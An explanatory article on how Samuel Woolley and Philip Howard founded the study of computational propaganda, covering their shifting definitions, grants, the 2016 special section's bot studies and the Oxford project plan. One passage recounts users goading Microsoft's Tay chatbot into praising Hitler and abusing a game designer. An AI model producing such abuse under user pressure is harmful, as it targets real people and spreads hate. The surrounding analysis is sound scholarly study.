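# How Samuel Woolley and Philip Howard founded the study of computational propaganda

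## What is computational propaganda, and how did Woolley and Howard come to define it?

Computational propaganda is the manipulation of public opinion over social media through automation, algorithms and human effort. Samuel Woolley and Philip Howard, who met at the University of Washington in Seattle, coined the term for a research grant that began in 2014. They have since defined it in several ways, and the differences affect which cases count.

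Most of the early work concerned bots. A bot is a program that performs tasks online automatically. A social bot runs a social media account, and a political bot is a social bot that someone uses to influence political discussion, often while the account passes for a person. Woolley described two common designs to Frauenfelder in *The Rise of Computational Propaganda*. Some bots post phrases that a programmer wrote in advance, along with links to articles. Others only retweet, and their makers sell them to anyone who wants retweets. Bots can post far more often than a human could. An account named Girl 4 Trump USA averaged 1,289 tweets a day and had posted 34,800 times before Twitter deleted it.

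Woolley and Howard (2016), in *Political Communication, Computational Propaganda, and Autonomous Agents*, list the usual jobs of a political bot: boosting a politician's follower numbers, retweeting a candidate, attacking opponents, and drowning out activists' conversations. Boosting followers takes no message at all, since a few thousand silent accounts are enough to make someone look popular. Woolley's name for this effect is "manufactured consensus". A botnet, a group of bots run together, pushes a topic until a platform's ranking algorithm counts the traffic as real interest and shows the topic to real people. (In computer security the word "botnet" has an older and wider sense, which covers networks of programs that send spam or knock websites offline.)

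### The collaboration and its starting point

Woolley began his doctorate in communication at Washington in 2013. He had earlier worked as an organising fellow on an Obama campaign. In *Sam Woolley* (2018), an interview for the American documentary series Frontline, he recalled seeing a lot of noise and many suspect accounts on social media during that campaign, the Arab Spring and Occupy Wall Street. At first he thought people had made the accounts to sell things. When he came to suspect political manipulation, he took the idea to Howard, his adviser. Howard was a sociologist by training who had written on information technology and political Islam and, with Muzammil Hussain, on the Arab Spring. Woolley managed the project from the start and spent months finding bot makers who would talk to him. By his account, Howard largely left him to it because he was busy with a book on the internet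 of things.

Howard moved to the Oxford Internet Institute in 2015, and Woolley became director of research on the project there. Howard is still at Oxford, where he directs the Programme on Democracy and Technology, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Philip Howard*. Woolley later joined the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California, and then the University of Texas at Austin. He was an assistant professor of journalism there at the time of Tech Policy Press' *Samuel Woolley on Manufacturing Consensus*, a podcast about one of his later books.

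In 2011, with few foreign reporters in Damascus, people outside Syria followed the uprising through Twitter hashtags such as #Syria, #Hama and #Daraa, and automated accounts flooded those hashtags. Howard (2015) wrote in *Computational Propaganda*, the description of work attached to his European grant, that an interest in this flooding "triggered" the proposal. In the National Endowment for Democracy's interview *Philip Howard on Computational Propaganda's Challenge to Democracy* (2017), he said the accounts posted so many soap opera stories, football scores and pictures of the beach that the hashtag stopped being a useful way to learn about the crisis. *Architecture for Understanding the Automated Imaginary* (Abokhodair, Woolley and colleagues, 2015), a conference paper that Howard co-authored, adds measurements from an earlier study of one Syrian botnet. The botnet ran for 35 weeks and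 produced more than 3,000 tweets a day in English and Arabic, some of them meant to turn readers' attention to protests in Bahrain and Libya.

It is less clear who ran the accounts. In the grant document, Howard suspected programmers working for the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker network that supports the government. Abokhodair and colleagues said the programmers worked for Syrian intelligence, and in the 2017 interview Howard relayed a belief that the government had hired a communications firm in Bahrain. These may be different sets of accounts. Howard also quoted a Syrian blogger, Anas Qtiesh, who reported a belief that intelligence agents with poor written Arabic and English were running the accounts. So the founding case probably involved people as well as programs, although the definition did not include people until several years later.

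Two public grants paid for the work. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research in the United States, awarded the University of Washington $218,825 for the period from 15 September 2014 to 31 August 2016, under a scheme for early exploratory ideas. The research portal CPS-VO lists the grant as *Computational Propaganda and The Production/Detection of Bots*, so the new term was already in the title. The European Research Council then gave Howard €1,980,112 for the five years from 1 July 2015 to 30 June 2020, according to the award's abstract, *Computational Propaganda* (Howard, 2018). In his application, he had valued the American grant at €160,000, about a twelfth of that amount.

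Sources differ on when the project began. Howard's Oxford page says "Since 2012" without linking the year to an event. Woolley begins his account in 2013, when he enrolled and approached Howard. He mentions 2012 only as the year of political manipulation on social media in Mexico, which the two had been following. Abokhodair and colleagues write that the project began in August 2014, in connection with building a data set of bot incidents, and American funding arrived the next month. The best starting date for an organised project with a team is 2014, since the earlier years cover the interest that led up to it.

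Computer scientists studied the subject first. In 2010 Zi Chu and colleagues sorted Twitter accounts into humans, bots and "cyborgs", which mix the two. In 2011 Jacob Ratkiewicz and colleagues published work on detecting political abuse on social media and on tracking astroturf, which is organised messaging made to look like spontaneous grassroots support. Also in 2011, Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues ran social bots on Facebook to see how readily people would befriend them. Panagiotis Metaxas and Eni Mustafaraj reported in *Science* in 2012 on suspicious Twitter accounts that had helped defame a Massachusetts Senate candidate in 2010. In *Bots and Computational Propaganda*, a review of the field, Woolley (2020) calls the work of Ratkiewicz, Metaxas and others "foundational". His claim for himself and Howard is narrower and seems fair. He says that social scientists had not studied the matter,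 and that nobody had interviewed the makers of political bots and compared the bots' use from country to country.

### How the wording changed

At first, "computational propaganda" meant little more than political botting. Abokhodair and colleagues used the term in 2015 to describe regimes using bots to manipulate public opinion. In the abstract of *Social Media, Revolution, and the Rise of the Political Bot*, a handbook chapter from the same period, Woolley and Howard also apply it to bots that powerful actors use for propaganda.

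Woolley and Howard formally defined computational propaganda in 2016, in their introduction to a set of articles they edited for the *International Journal of Communication*. They described it as an "assemblage of social media platforms, autonomous agents, and big data" that is "tasked with the manipulation of public opinion". In the social study of technology, an assemblage is an arrangement of different parts that produce effects together. The autonomous agents are mainly bots, and the big data are records of people's behaviour that help the agents engage those people on political issues.

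Most people now quote a different wording, from *Computational Propaganda Worldwide* (Woolley and Howard, 2017), the Oxford project's overview of nine country studies. It defines computational propaganda as the use of "algorithms, automation, and human curation" to "purposefully distribute misleading information ...". Human curation means people choosing, writing, timing and steering what spreads.

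Woolley and Howard credited this sentence to "Woolley & Howard, 2016", apparently by mistake. The definitions section of the 2016 introduction contains the assemblage definition but not this sentence, which is also missing from the abstract of their other joint text of 2016, the handbook chapter. Woolley's 2020 review attributes both wordings to the 2016 introduction, while *What is computational propaganda?*, the Oxford Internet Institute's explainer for the public, attributes the familiar one to a work of 2018. Immediately after the definition in the 2017 overview, Woolley and Howard write that computational propaganda involves learning from and mimicking real people in order to manipulate opinion, which is nearly word for word how they had defined *political bots* in 2016. The 2017 overview is the safest source to cite for the familiar wording.

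A third definition recurs in the project's reports on "cyber troops", their name for government or party actors whose job is to manipulate opinion online. The 2018 report, *Challenging Truth and Trust*, defines computational propaganda as "the use of automation, algorithms and big-data analytics to manipulate ...", again with a 2016 citation. Bradshaw and Howard (2019), in *2019 Global Inventory of Organised Social Media Manipulation*, softened "manipulate" to "shape". The "assemblage" definition reappeared, with algorithms added, in the abstract for the introduction to Woolley and Howard's (2018) book of country studies, *Computational Propaganda*. The last report to the European funder, CORDIS's *Computational Propaganda*, gives a hybrid definition.

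| Text | Kind of thing | Means | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abokhodair and colleagues, 2015 | a use of tools | bots | manipulating public opinion |
| Woolley and Howard, 2016 | an assemblage | platforms, autonomous agents, big data | manipulating public opinion |
| Woolley and Howard, 2017 | a use of tools and people | algorithms, automation, human curation | purposefully distributing misleading information |
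| *Challenging Truth and Trust*, 2018 | a use of tools | automation, algorithms, big-data analytics | manipulating public life |
| Woolley and Howard, 2018 | an assemblage | platforms, autonomous agents, algorithms, big data | manipulating public opinion |
| Bradshaw and Howard, 2019 | a use of tools | algorithms, automation, big data | shaping public life |
| CORDIS, final report | a use of tools | algorithms, automation, big-data analytics | purposefully spreading manipulative and misleading messages |

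In 2016 Woolley and Howard defined computational propaganda as an assemblage with a function, but left open who gave it that function. In 2017 they defined it as a "use", which implies a user. The new definition also explicitly included people and dropped autonomous agents and big data. The country studies are a likely reason for these changes. In Taiwan the researchers found mainland Chinese propaganda that was heavily coordinated but not fully automated, and Woolley and Howard concluded that the most powerful forms had "bots and trolls working together". (Trolls are people who harass or provoke others online.) They had already given people some place in their 2016 introduction, where they called the tools "scaffolding for human control" and defined social media broadly enough to include the people and organisations that use them.

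The change in aim matters more. The 2016 wording requires an intent to manipulate but allows any content, while the 2017 wording requires that the information mislead and that someone distribute it on purpose. It isn't clear whether that person must also know that it misleads, so a supporter who believes a false story and sets bots to spread it may or may not count. The 2017 sentence also leaves out public opinion, so on its own it covers a botnet that sells fake diet pills. Only the surrounding sentences limit the definition to politics.

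### Three cases

The 2016 definition covers bots that amplify true messages whenever the aim is to manipulate opinion, but the 2017 definition, read literally, does not. The 2017 wording also excludes the Syrian flood, which is awkward, because football scores and beach photographs are not misleading information. It excludes bots that only add to a follower count as well, since they distribute no content.

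The obvious fix is to say that the deception lies in who seems to be speaking and how many speakers there seem to be. Woolley and Howard had made that argument soon after winning the American grant, in *Bad News Bots*, an essay for the technology and politics website TechPresident. They compared bots to push polls, campaign calls disguised as opinion surveys, because both get people's attention under false pretences. This fix works, but if a false identity is enough to make information misleading, then every bot that poses as a person qualifies, whatever it posts, and the condition about content no longer excludes much.

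Paid human commenters who use no automation fit the 2016 definition badly, since no autonomous agent is involved. Whether the 2017 definition covers them depends on whether the "and" in its list of algorithms, automation and human curation means that all three must be present. Practice at Oxford has leaned towards not requiring all three. The public explainer lists amplification by "bots or paid commentators" among the common strategies, and Woolley and Howard's 2017 overview includes their finding of opinion manipulation without automation on China's Weibo. Counting a platform's ranking algorithm as the required algorithm would make the definition too broad, because that algorithm handles every post, and even a politician who lies under her own name would then be producing computational propaganda.

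A labelled bot that publishes accurate information usually falls clearly outside both the 2016 and 2017 definitions. The *Los Angeles Times*, for example, has a program that writes and posts earthquake reports, and neither definition can reasonably be read to cover it. Political bots are harder to classify. Some announce on Twitter whenever someone edits Wikipedia from a government computer. Each post may be accurate, yet one of the 2016 articles found that such bots cast government contributions in a negative light. If a bot's maker wanted that effect, the 2016 definition arguably applies. The 2017 definition applies only if a selection of true facts can mislead, as propagandists have long known it can. Woolley and Howard were cautious even about helpful automation, writing that the overall impact of the public-service bots in their Canadian study was "uncertain".

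### The technical and the social side

The same year, Howard and his Oxford colleague Gillian Bolsover divided the concept into a technical half and a social half in *Computational Propaganda and Political Big Data*, an introduction to a journal issue (Bolsover and Howard, 2017). The technical half is the assemblage wording, which they correctly credit to the 2016 introduction. The social half starts from propaganda in general, which they define as communication that deliberately misrepresents symbols, appeals to emotion and prejudice, and bypasses rational thought to achieve its creator's goal. Computational propaganda is then any propaganda that people create or spread by computational means.

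Bolsover and Howard thought researchers needed to understand both the technical and the social sides of computational propaganda. Researchers can't investigate what propagandists do without comparable technical skill. But if they see only variables, models and code, they make the phenomenon look neutral and inevitable, which suits the people who make the propaganda and the firms that profit from it. For example, one paper submitted to Bolsover and Howard had tried to predict protests from Twitter data, on the ground that protests cause disruption. They feared that governments could use such a tool against lawful dissent.

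The division helps to explain why the definitions coexist. The assemblage definition lists the equipment a researcher can look for. The 2017 wording, which includes deliberate misrepresentation, is closer to the social half and has the same problem with football scores. Under the social half, almost any propaganda counts as "computational", since almost everyone now writes and publishes by computer.

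### Rival terms and the objection to breadth

Woolley notes that other researchers use the terms "information operations", "information warfare", "influence operations" or "online astroturfing" for much the same subject. The terms with "operations" and "warfare" come from military and security usage and emphasise an organised actor with a strategic goal, often a state. Astroturfing means faking popular support, with or without software. In 2018 Facebook adopted the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of accounts or pages that work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing.

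Facebook's term handles two of the three cases better. It covers the Syrian accounts and commenters with false identities, even if their posts are true or typed by hand, and it excludes the earthquake bot. But it is hard for outsiders to apply, because the platforms hold the evidence of coordination and outsiders can seldom see it. Woolley told Frontline that no social media company had ever been willing to share data with the project. The term also fails to cover a party that openly uses personal data to target voters with deceptive advertisements, which the cyber-troops wording includes.

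The main complaint against Woolley and Howard's concept is that it is too broad. In *Challenging Truth and Trust*, the term covers "fake news", illegal data harvesting, foreign influence operations, the amplification of hate speech, and clickbait. These have different authors and motives, so a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Clickbait, for example, is often just a way to earn advertising money. Even the narrower term "bot" has no settled definition. In a passage that Woolley quotes from *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, a typology of automated accounts, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) argued that policymakers must better understand how researchers define and measure bots before they can intervene successfully.

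Woolley's 2020 review suggests a reply to the objection that the term is too broad. He presents computational propaganda as one umbrella term among several, and holds that it is "still propaganda" and that what is new is the scale that software and social media allow. On this view, which the Taiwanese case supports, breadth is not a defect because the parts occur together. A single campaign may use bots, hired trolls, false stories and targeted advertisements, and a researcher who studied only the bots would miss how it worked.

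The reply is good enough for naming a field of research but weaker for counting cases. Bradshaw and Howard reported organised manipulation campaigns in 70 countries in 2019, up from 28 in 2017. In each of the 70, they found at least one party or government agency "using social media to shape public attitudes domestically". That description also fits ordinary election campaigning, so the figure depends on whatever stricter rule the coders used to decide what was manipulation.

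## What did the 2016 special section argue?

Woolley and Howard set out their 2016 definition of computational propaganda in the introduction to "Automation, Algorithms, and Politics", a special section of nine articles in the *International Journal of Communication*. They wanted scholars of political communication to study bots and algorithms, and proposed methods for doing so. Howard (2016) called the collection a "special issue on political bots" when he announced it on 14 October in an email titled *Special Section on Automation, Algorithms, and Politics*. Three of the nine articles are mainly about other subjects, and only one tests whether bots can sway a political conversation.

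Woolley and Howard issued the call for papers in December 2015 and received 30 submissions. They rejected five as off topic, reviewed the other 25, and chose 15 for a workshop in Fukuoka, Japan, on 8 June 2016, just before the annual meeting of the International Communication Association. Howard's European grant supported the workshop. Each paper had a respondent, and a rapporteur wrote down the group's questions for the author. The editors also considered papers from the main conference. They then invited revised versions of the most advanced manuscripts and reviewed these again with the journal's editing team. Most of the articles carry submission dates in late July or August, so the last stage took less than three months.

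### The editors' case

Woolley and Howard argued that bots had a political role that computer scientists and policymakers often missed. They treated bot traffic as a nuisance, and system administrators just shut the accounts down. Lobbyists, defence contractors and campaigns can act through bots, which makes it hard to trace who is responsible for a message, and even the programmers can't always predict what a bot will do once it interacts with real users. Bots are also biased, because people write them to promote one side of an argument. Deleting an account removes its messages but doesn't reveal who paid for them or why. The editors therefore wanted research on the people who make bots and on how their techniques spread.

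They went further and called computational propaganda "one of the most socially significant impacts" of computer science and engineering. This is a claim about effects, and their first methodological commitment made it harder to test. They rejected what they called hard determinism, which requires researchers to show that technology is the clear cause of a social effect. They preferred "soft determinism", in which a technology's capacities and limits set bounds on what people do without being the sole cause. For example, Twitter's rules on automation made botnets possible, but people still had to want to use them. This is a sensible way to describe how people use a tool, but the editors still need causal evidence for their claim that bots and opaque algorithms "threaten to undermine" the political potential of social media.

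Second, Woolley and Howard committed to network ethnography, Howard's method of observing a technology's designers and tracing what they build through to its users. They expected that combining this fieldwork with large-scale data analysis would become standard, and that regression models, which had served scholars working from opinion surveys, would "take a backseat". The combination works well for studying who builds bots and how their messages spread. It is weaker for studying persuasion, because a record of posts and retweets doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Surveys and experiments are still the obvious ways to find that out.

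The editors also wrote that the contributors used various forms of network ethnography, which was a loose description of their methods. One team interviewed bot makers and analysed what their bots posted. One researcher worked almost entirely from records on a code-sharing site, and another group ran an experiment.

### Three empirical studies

Kollanyi (2016), in *Where Do Bots Come From?*, looked for bot makers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In April 2016 he searched for projects that mentioned Twitter bots in their name, description or readme file (a short guide to the code), and found 4,106. Programmers had published almost 100 such projects in 2008 and 2009. The total reached 1,000 by 2013 and had quadrupled by the time of the search. Kollanyi calls the growth exponential, but GitHub was also growing fast, and the count left out projects deleted before the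 search.

Most of these bots were small hobby projects. Almost 90% had only one author each, and 37% were not updated after the first 24 hours. Kollanyi read all the short descriptions and found 41 projects, about 1%, that referred directly to politics. A keyword search of the readme files found 50, many of them the same projects. He defined "political" broadly, to include bots that post government data or raise awareness of an issue. Most of the political bots he found offered useful information. One posted live results from elections to the Montana House, and another retweeted members of Congress whenever they mentioned firearms. Others were satirical, such as one that mixed Donald Trump's tweets with Mussolini's autobiography.

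Few of these seem to be political bots as the editors define them, which must mimic people to manipulate opinion. Kollanyi notes that most developers probably don't want their names on malicious code, so his 1% isn't a reliable estimate of how many of the bots running on Twitter were political. He also points out that people can adapt general-purpose code, and that someone without advanced skills or much money could now deploy a bot. He describes this as a possible "democratization" of the tools.

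In *Bots and Political Influence*, Murthy, Powell and colleagues (2016) suggest that deploying a bot is much easier than getting anyone to notice it. They asked 12 student volunteers to tweet from new accounts during three British political broadcasts in March 2015, shortly before the general election: Prime Minister's Questions, an edition of the BBC's *Question Time*, and the party leaders' interviews in *Battle for Number 10*. Half of the accounts had bots attached. Every five minutes the software tried to follow up to 100 accounts that had used the broadcast's hashtag, and it retweeted posts containing it. The researchers collected between 63,000 and 99,000 tweets for each hashtag.

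None of the volunteers' accounts, with or without a bot, gained a retweet or a mention. Of the nine accounts listed in the results, the five that followed other people ended with 1 to 12 followers, and the four that followed nobody ended with 0 to 2. Murthy and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of several kinds of "capital". The accounts were new and had no audience, the volunteers had not been regular participants in those conversations, and the researchers had neither the expertise nor the money to buy better bots. The more effective bots often run on hijacked accounts, which no university ethics committee would have approved. The researchers therefore suspected that "the most effective bots may be the ones we cannot study".

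They call this a very small experiment. The bots may also have done much less than planned, since none of the listed accounts ended up following more than 97 people, although the software was supposed to try to follow up to 100 every five minutes. The paper also describes the bots inconsistently. In the methods section they retweet posts from the hashtag, but in the discussion they repeat the volunteers' own posts. The difference matters because retweeting strangers would have done little to spread the volunteers' messages.

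Woolley and Howard summarise the result as showing that bot campaigns need significant social, temporal and monetary capital to succeed. But the experiment had no well-funded bots for comparison, so it shows only that one cheap attempt failed. Murthy and colleagues cite Mexico, Venezuela, Turkey and Russia as places where bots did have influence, but that evidence comes from other people's work.

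The third study, *Keeping Ottawa Honest—One Tweet at a Time?* (Ford, Dubois and Puschmann, 2016), examined @GCCAedits, a bot that announces Canadian government edits to Wikipedia. Nick Ruest, a university librarian, set it up. Bots of this kind compare Wikipedia's live record of edits with a list of government internet addresses and tweet any match. Tom Scott, a British internet personality, created the first, @ParliamentEdits, in July 2014 to report edits that people in the British Parliament made without logging in. Ed Summers, an American developer, wrote code that others could reuse, and by 2016 there were at least 81 such bots.

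They downloaded 24,106 tweets reporting edits, categorised a random sample of 350, and read 19 news articles that mentioned the bot. More than 40% of the sampled edits were simple changes to spelling, grammar or formatting, and fewer than 10% were substantial changes of more than a sentence. The most edited page was about a navy ship, HMCS Algonquin, and none of the top 15 was about a politician, party or scandal. Journalists instead wrote about the removal of embarrassing passages from politicians' biographies, about vandalism, and about trivia such as whether a Caramilk is a "chocolate bar" or a "candy bar". Only one article acknowledged that an edit might not be nefarious.

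Ford and colleagues blame both the bots and the reporting for the negative picture of government editing. The evidence is stronger against the reporting, since the bot @GCCAedits announced every edit in the same format, whether it concerned a scandal or only changed punctuation. But the bot's makers chose whom to watch and labelled the edits "anonymous". That word sounds secretive, although an edit made without logging in exposes the editor's internet address.

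Reported edits fell over time, and Ford and colleagues think bad publicity probably led officials to log in under usernames, which the bot can't track. They had no data to confirm this, although a former ministerial staffer told them he had recognised a colleague's edit and warned them about the bot. Clarke and Dubois followed this up in *The impact and ethics of Twitter Wikiedit bots* by analysing 800 Canadian government edits. Their research found that government managers had hunted for the civil servants responsible for edits that attracted bad press, and had spent considerable resources on handling the media, according to a National Post story quoted by Price (2020) in *Federal Government Went on 'Draconian Witch Hunts' After News Stories on Wikipedia*. This supports the idea of a chilling effect and means that an openly labelled bot with accurate posts can still do harm.

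### Who is responsible for what a bot does?

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, which learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users goaded it into praising Hitler and abusing a game designer, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users, but critics faulted it for releasing a bot that people could easily abuse on a platform known for harassment.

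Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and read them for recurring themes. Some people saw Tay as a victim that had merely reflected its users' ugliness, while others saw a threat and compared it with Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy find both views unsatisfying because each assigns all the agency either to people or to the machine. They propose "symbiotic agency", meaning that a bot's behavior results from its design together with what users expect of it and do to it. As evidence they point to XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with functionally similar code that chatted with millions of people in China without such a collapse.

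The comparison shows that code alone did not determine the outcome. But the two bots had different users and ran on different platforms, so it can't show which difference mattered. Neff and Nagy also don't report how many tweets fell under each theme. "Symbiotic agency" is more useful for describing what happened than for assigning blame, because Microsoft chose the platform and the safeguards, whatever users did afterward. Tay also wasn't a political bot, since everyone knew it was software.

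Guilbeault (2016), in *Growing Bot Security*, places more responsibility on platforms. He argues that bots succeed because social media makes people easy to imitate, even without artificial intelligence. A profile page reduces a personality to a photograph and a few standard fields. Follower counts reward people for connecting with strangers, and short, disconnected messages make a script harder to notice. In one earlier study he cites, botnets infiltrated Facebook with a success rate above 80%. He therefore expects detection software and public education to keep failing until platforms change the features that bots exploit.

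Guilbeault presents this as an argument that bots have agency. Aristotle tied political agency to *ethos*, the character a speaker presents to an audience, and earlier scholars had denied that bots could construct one. Guilbeault replies that on social media the platform supplies most of that character, for people and bots alike. His practical advice doesn't depend on whether bots have agency, since a platform could make them less effective by hiding follower counts either way.

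*When Bots Tweet* (Maréchal, 2016) instead proposes three rules: bots should be clearly labelled, bots should not contact other users without consent, and their operators should use collected information only for disclosed purposes. The labelling rule alone would ban any political bot that passes for a person. The Wikipedia bots seem to satisfy all three rules, so the rules would not have prevented the Canadian witch hunts. Woolley and Howard describe Maréchal as arguing for state oversight of algorithmic bias, but her abstract concerns platforms' responsibility to respect human rights and builds on the platforms' existing policies.

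Brent Mittelstadt's article is about systems that personalise what each user sees. According to Woolley and Howard, he argues that platforms should be responsible for auditing these systems for political bias. Platforms have the data and access to do this, but they also have an interest in the result, which is a reason to want outside checks as well.

### Auditing algorithms and the Sandvig lawsuit

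*When the Algorithm Itself Is a Racist* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2016) discusses face detection, not political bots. It starts with a Hewlett-Packard webcam that tracked a white woman's face but ignored her black colleague's. Other scholars had warned against judging an algorithm apart from the people and institutions around it. Sandvig and colleagues reply that the technical details matter, because engineers have several ways of finding a face. One method looks for patterns of light and dark around the eyes and cheekbones, which works less well on dark skin. Another searches for a range of skin colours that someone has to define in advance. Methods that look for the edges of a body depend more on the background.

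They then imagine a surveillance camera that selects people by skin colour. The algorithm may be racist in one setting and harmless in another if it is judged by its consequences, since even the local light affects whom it selects. Under a duty-based ethics, it may be wrong to consider skin colour at all, whatever the results. The editors present this as a demonstration that researchers can audit an algorithm for ethical problems. The exercise is closer to reading published code than to testing a live system, and platforms seldom publish their code.

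Outsiders usually have to test a live system by creating fictitious users and comparing how it treats them. That often breaks a website's terms of service, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, arguably made it a crime. Sandvig and others sued the US government in June 2016. They wanted to create fake profiles of job and housing seekers to look for discrimination. Woolley and Howard reported that Sandvig argued the First Amendment protected such experiments. He also argued that the law denied due process, because a site could make ordinary activity an offence by changing its terms without notice.

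The researchers got most of what they needed in March 2020, when a federal district judge in Washington held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself violate the act. Since the planned research was therefore not a crime under that law, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding the First Amendment question. The following year the Supreme Court also read the act narrowly, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Neither decision requires a platform to share data or allow fake accounts, so the access that the editors demanded in 2016 still depends largely on the companies.

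### Shorey and Howard's agenda

Shorey and Howard (2016) close the collection with *Automation, Big Data, and Politics*, a review of research critical of big data, by which they mean large amounts of information about many people that others can search and combine. They sort the criticism into three kinds. Some scholars doubt that the data are accurate or support the conclusions people draw from them. Others object to collection without consent. A third group argues that the methods of analysis build in existing biases, as when an employer's software favours applicants who resemble the current staff.

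The review covers 13 domains:

- banking and credit
- business
- discrimination and civil rights
- democracy, elections and national security
- journalism and news production
- education
- health
- work and labour
- urban life, smart cities and the internet of things
- policing and incarceration
- robotics and automation
- communication policy
- privacy, security and surveillance

Shorey and Howard say very little here about political bots. In discussing elections, they spend one sentence on bots that attack activists and spread propaganda. They give more room to a Facebook study of 61 million users, which indicated that a button for announcing that one had voted encouraged friends to vote too. In discussing banking, they mention a false tweet sent from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013. Trading programs reacted to it, and the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. They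 argue that bots belong to a larger set of questions about automated decisions, which fits the editors' first definition of computational propaganda, since that definition included big data.

Shorey and Howard named five gaps in the research. They thought scholars knew very little about how people manipulated algorithms on Chinese platforms such as Weibo and WeChat, although China was selling its technology to other authoritarian governments. They also asked which countries interfere in public debate in democracies, how often, and by what means. The other three gaps were civic engagement in Latin America, the use of big data in public services such as policing, and its use in national security and foreign affairs.

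Shorey and Howard's question about foreign interference was timely, since they submitted the article in August 2016, before the US government publicly accused Russia of interfering in that year's presidential election. They were also hopeful about Latin America, where they expected Chile to rewrite its constitution within two years, perhaps with public contributions online. The drafting began only in 2021, and voters rejected both of the resulting texts.

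To fill the gaps, Shorey and Howard urged audit studies, network ethnography, and research on the political economy of algorithms, meaning who pays for, owns and profits from them. They explained only auditing in any detail, in which a researcher can examine the code, observe real users, or create fictitious ones. They also wanted "mainstreaming", so that journalists, policymakers and other social scientists would use this research.

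The list is useful as an agenda but isn't a systematic survey. Shorey and Howard chose the domains in conversation with other researchers and identified the gaps from discussions with 26 experts, whom they name. They don't describe a literature search, so the gaps are subjects that these experts thought were neglected.

### The figures on how common bots are

Woolley and Howard write that bots make up nearly 50% of online traffic and that about 30 million active Twitter accounts are "bot driven" and mimic human users. They use these figures to argue that their subject is urgent, though neither figure is specifically about political bots.

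The traffic figure comes from a 2015 report by Incapsula, a web security company. It covers automated visits to websites, including those by the programs search engines use to index pages. These programs can visit millions of pages without posting on social media. Guilbeault repeats the figure, as do Shorey and Howard, so three of the ten texts in the collection use it to suggest how common bots are.

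The editors cite a 2014 news article for the Twitter figure, headlined "Twitter acknowledges 23 million active users are actually bots". They don't explain how 23 million became 30 million. Even the lower number is doubtful, because it comes from a company filing in which Twitter estimated that up to 8.5% of active users had apps that might contact its servers automatically. That can include a person whose phone fetches new tweets in the background. Ford and colleagues used a better source, a research article citing studies that put bots at 10–16% of Twitter accounts, though this figure also includes bots of every kind.

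The same pages of the introduction contain other careless statistics. The editors define "digital natives" as people born since the turn of the century in countries full of connected devices, then write that they were the majority of internet users by 2010, when the oldest were about ten. They also write that at least 80% of people were online in most countries, though fewer than half of the world's people were online at the time.

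These points don't refute the argument that bots are a political matter. A few hundred accounts can disrupt a hashtag, as in Syria, even if political bots are a tiny share of all automation. But the collection doesn't estimate how many political bots there were, and its only experiment on their influence found almost no effect. In 2016 the evidence for the scale of the problem came from incidents that journalists and other researchers had reported.

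### Who took up the term

Most of the first people to use the term "computational propaganda" were connected with the project. Elizabeth Dubois, who had studied the Wikipedia bots, later wrote about Canada with Fenwick McKelvey. *Political Bots* lists their 2017 study of computational propaganda in Canada and a chapter in Woolley and Howard's 2018 book. Woolley used the term in the title of his 2020 review, *Bots and Computational Propaganda*. These works show that the network grew, but they are weak evidence that the wider discipline preferred the term to "influence operations" or "disinformation".

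Computer scientists are a better test, because many of them had no tie to Oxford and some use the term differently. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection*, published in 2020 by Giovanni Da San Martino and colleagues, covers two lines of work. In one, researchers look for coordinated networks of accounts, which is close to Woolley and Howard's subject. In the other, they train software to find propaganda techniques in text, such as loaded language, name-calling and appeals to fear. The propaganda in this second line of work often involves no computing. A newspaper column that a person wrote and published without bots can contain all of these techniques, but it falls outside the 2016 definition.

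## How did the Oxford project plan to study bots, and what did it do?

Howard's five-year European grant had been running for 15 months when the special section came out in October 2016. In the grant agreement, he had planned to find out who makes political bots and why, what effect the bots have on political discussion, and whether researchers can predict where they will appear. The project later produced a good deal of evidence about the makers and their techniques, but much less about the bots' effects.

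The question about effects grew partly out of Howard's work on the Arab Spring. By the time President Ben Ali of Tunisia resigned in January 2011, 20% of the country's blogs were discussing his leadership, and more than 1,000 people a day were tweeting about political change. Howard reasoned that if researchers could watch anger spread like this, a government might want bots that could stop it. He also wanted to find the point at which real people accept a bot's message and start passing it on.

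### The plan

Howard planned to start by interviewing three groups: people who make political bots, engineers at social media companies who look for bots, and outside researchers who detect them. Some of the makers worked for major advertising firms, and he already had contacts in Russia, Bahrain and Hungary. Each interviewee could point the team to other people and tell them about incidents to investigate. He scheduled the fieldwork in two rounds, from late 2015 to early 2017 and from late 2018 to early 2020.

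The next step was an event data set, a table of incidents that trained readers code from news reports and other sources. Student coders would record each bot's platform and author, the date and speed of its deployment, its messages, and the outcome for the attacker and the target. The unit of analysis was the bot campaign and the unit of observation was the news report, so ten newspaper reports about one botnet would produce a single row.

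The coders would therefore depend on reporters to tell bots from people. This was already a problem in the proposal, where Howard wrote that someone had recently used bots to shape what readers saw on a major British newspaper. The *Guardian* column he cited had a headline about pro-Russian "trolling" in the comments, and trolls are often people. He acknowledged that media bias was a concern and hoped to reduce it by using many outlets and checking them against the interviews. He expected to come close to collecting "the universe of cases".

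Members of the public would use a website to nominate suspicious hashtags and accounts for the detector, and simple programs would track them live. Howard also wanted "crowd-seeding", which meant recruiting people in each country who must report regularly, so that the nominations didn't all come from places with many volunteers. The team also planned to build and release its own bots to learn how to spot others. Doing so would have raised the same ethical problem that limited Murthy and colleagues' experiment.

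Howard didn't want to wait for journals to publish the results. He promised new data every year, an annual workshop in Budapest for researchers, companies and policymakers, and a steady supply of policy papers and blog posts for journalists.

### Fuzzy-set analysis and the missing failures

Howard planned to analyse the incidents with ordinary statistics and with fuzzy-set analysis, in which each case belongs to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. For example, a campaign that a ministry ordered from a private firm might score 0.7 for "state-run". The method suited the project because bot campaigns are few and varied, and several conditions may have to combine to produce an effect. Howard's doctoral supervisor, the sociologist Charles Ragin, had developed the method, and Howard had already used it to study technology and political Islam in 75 countries.

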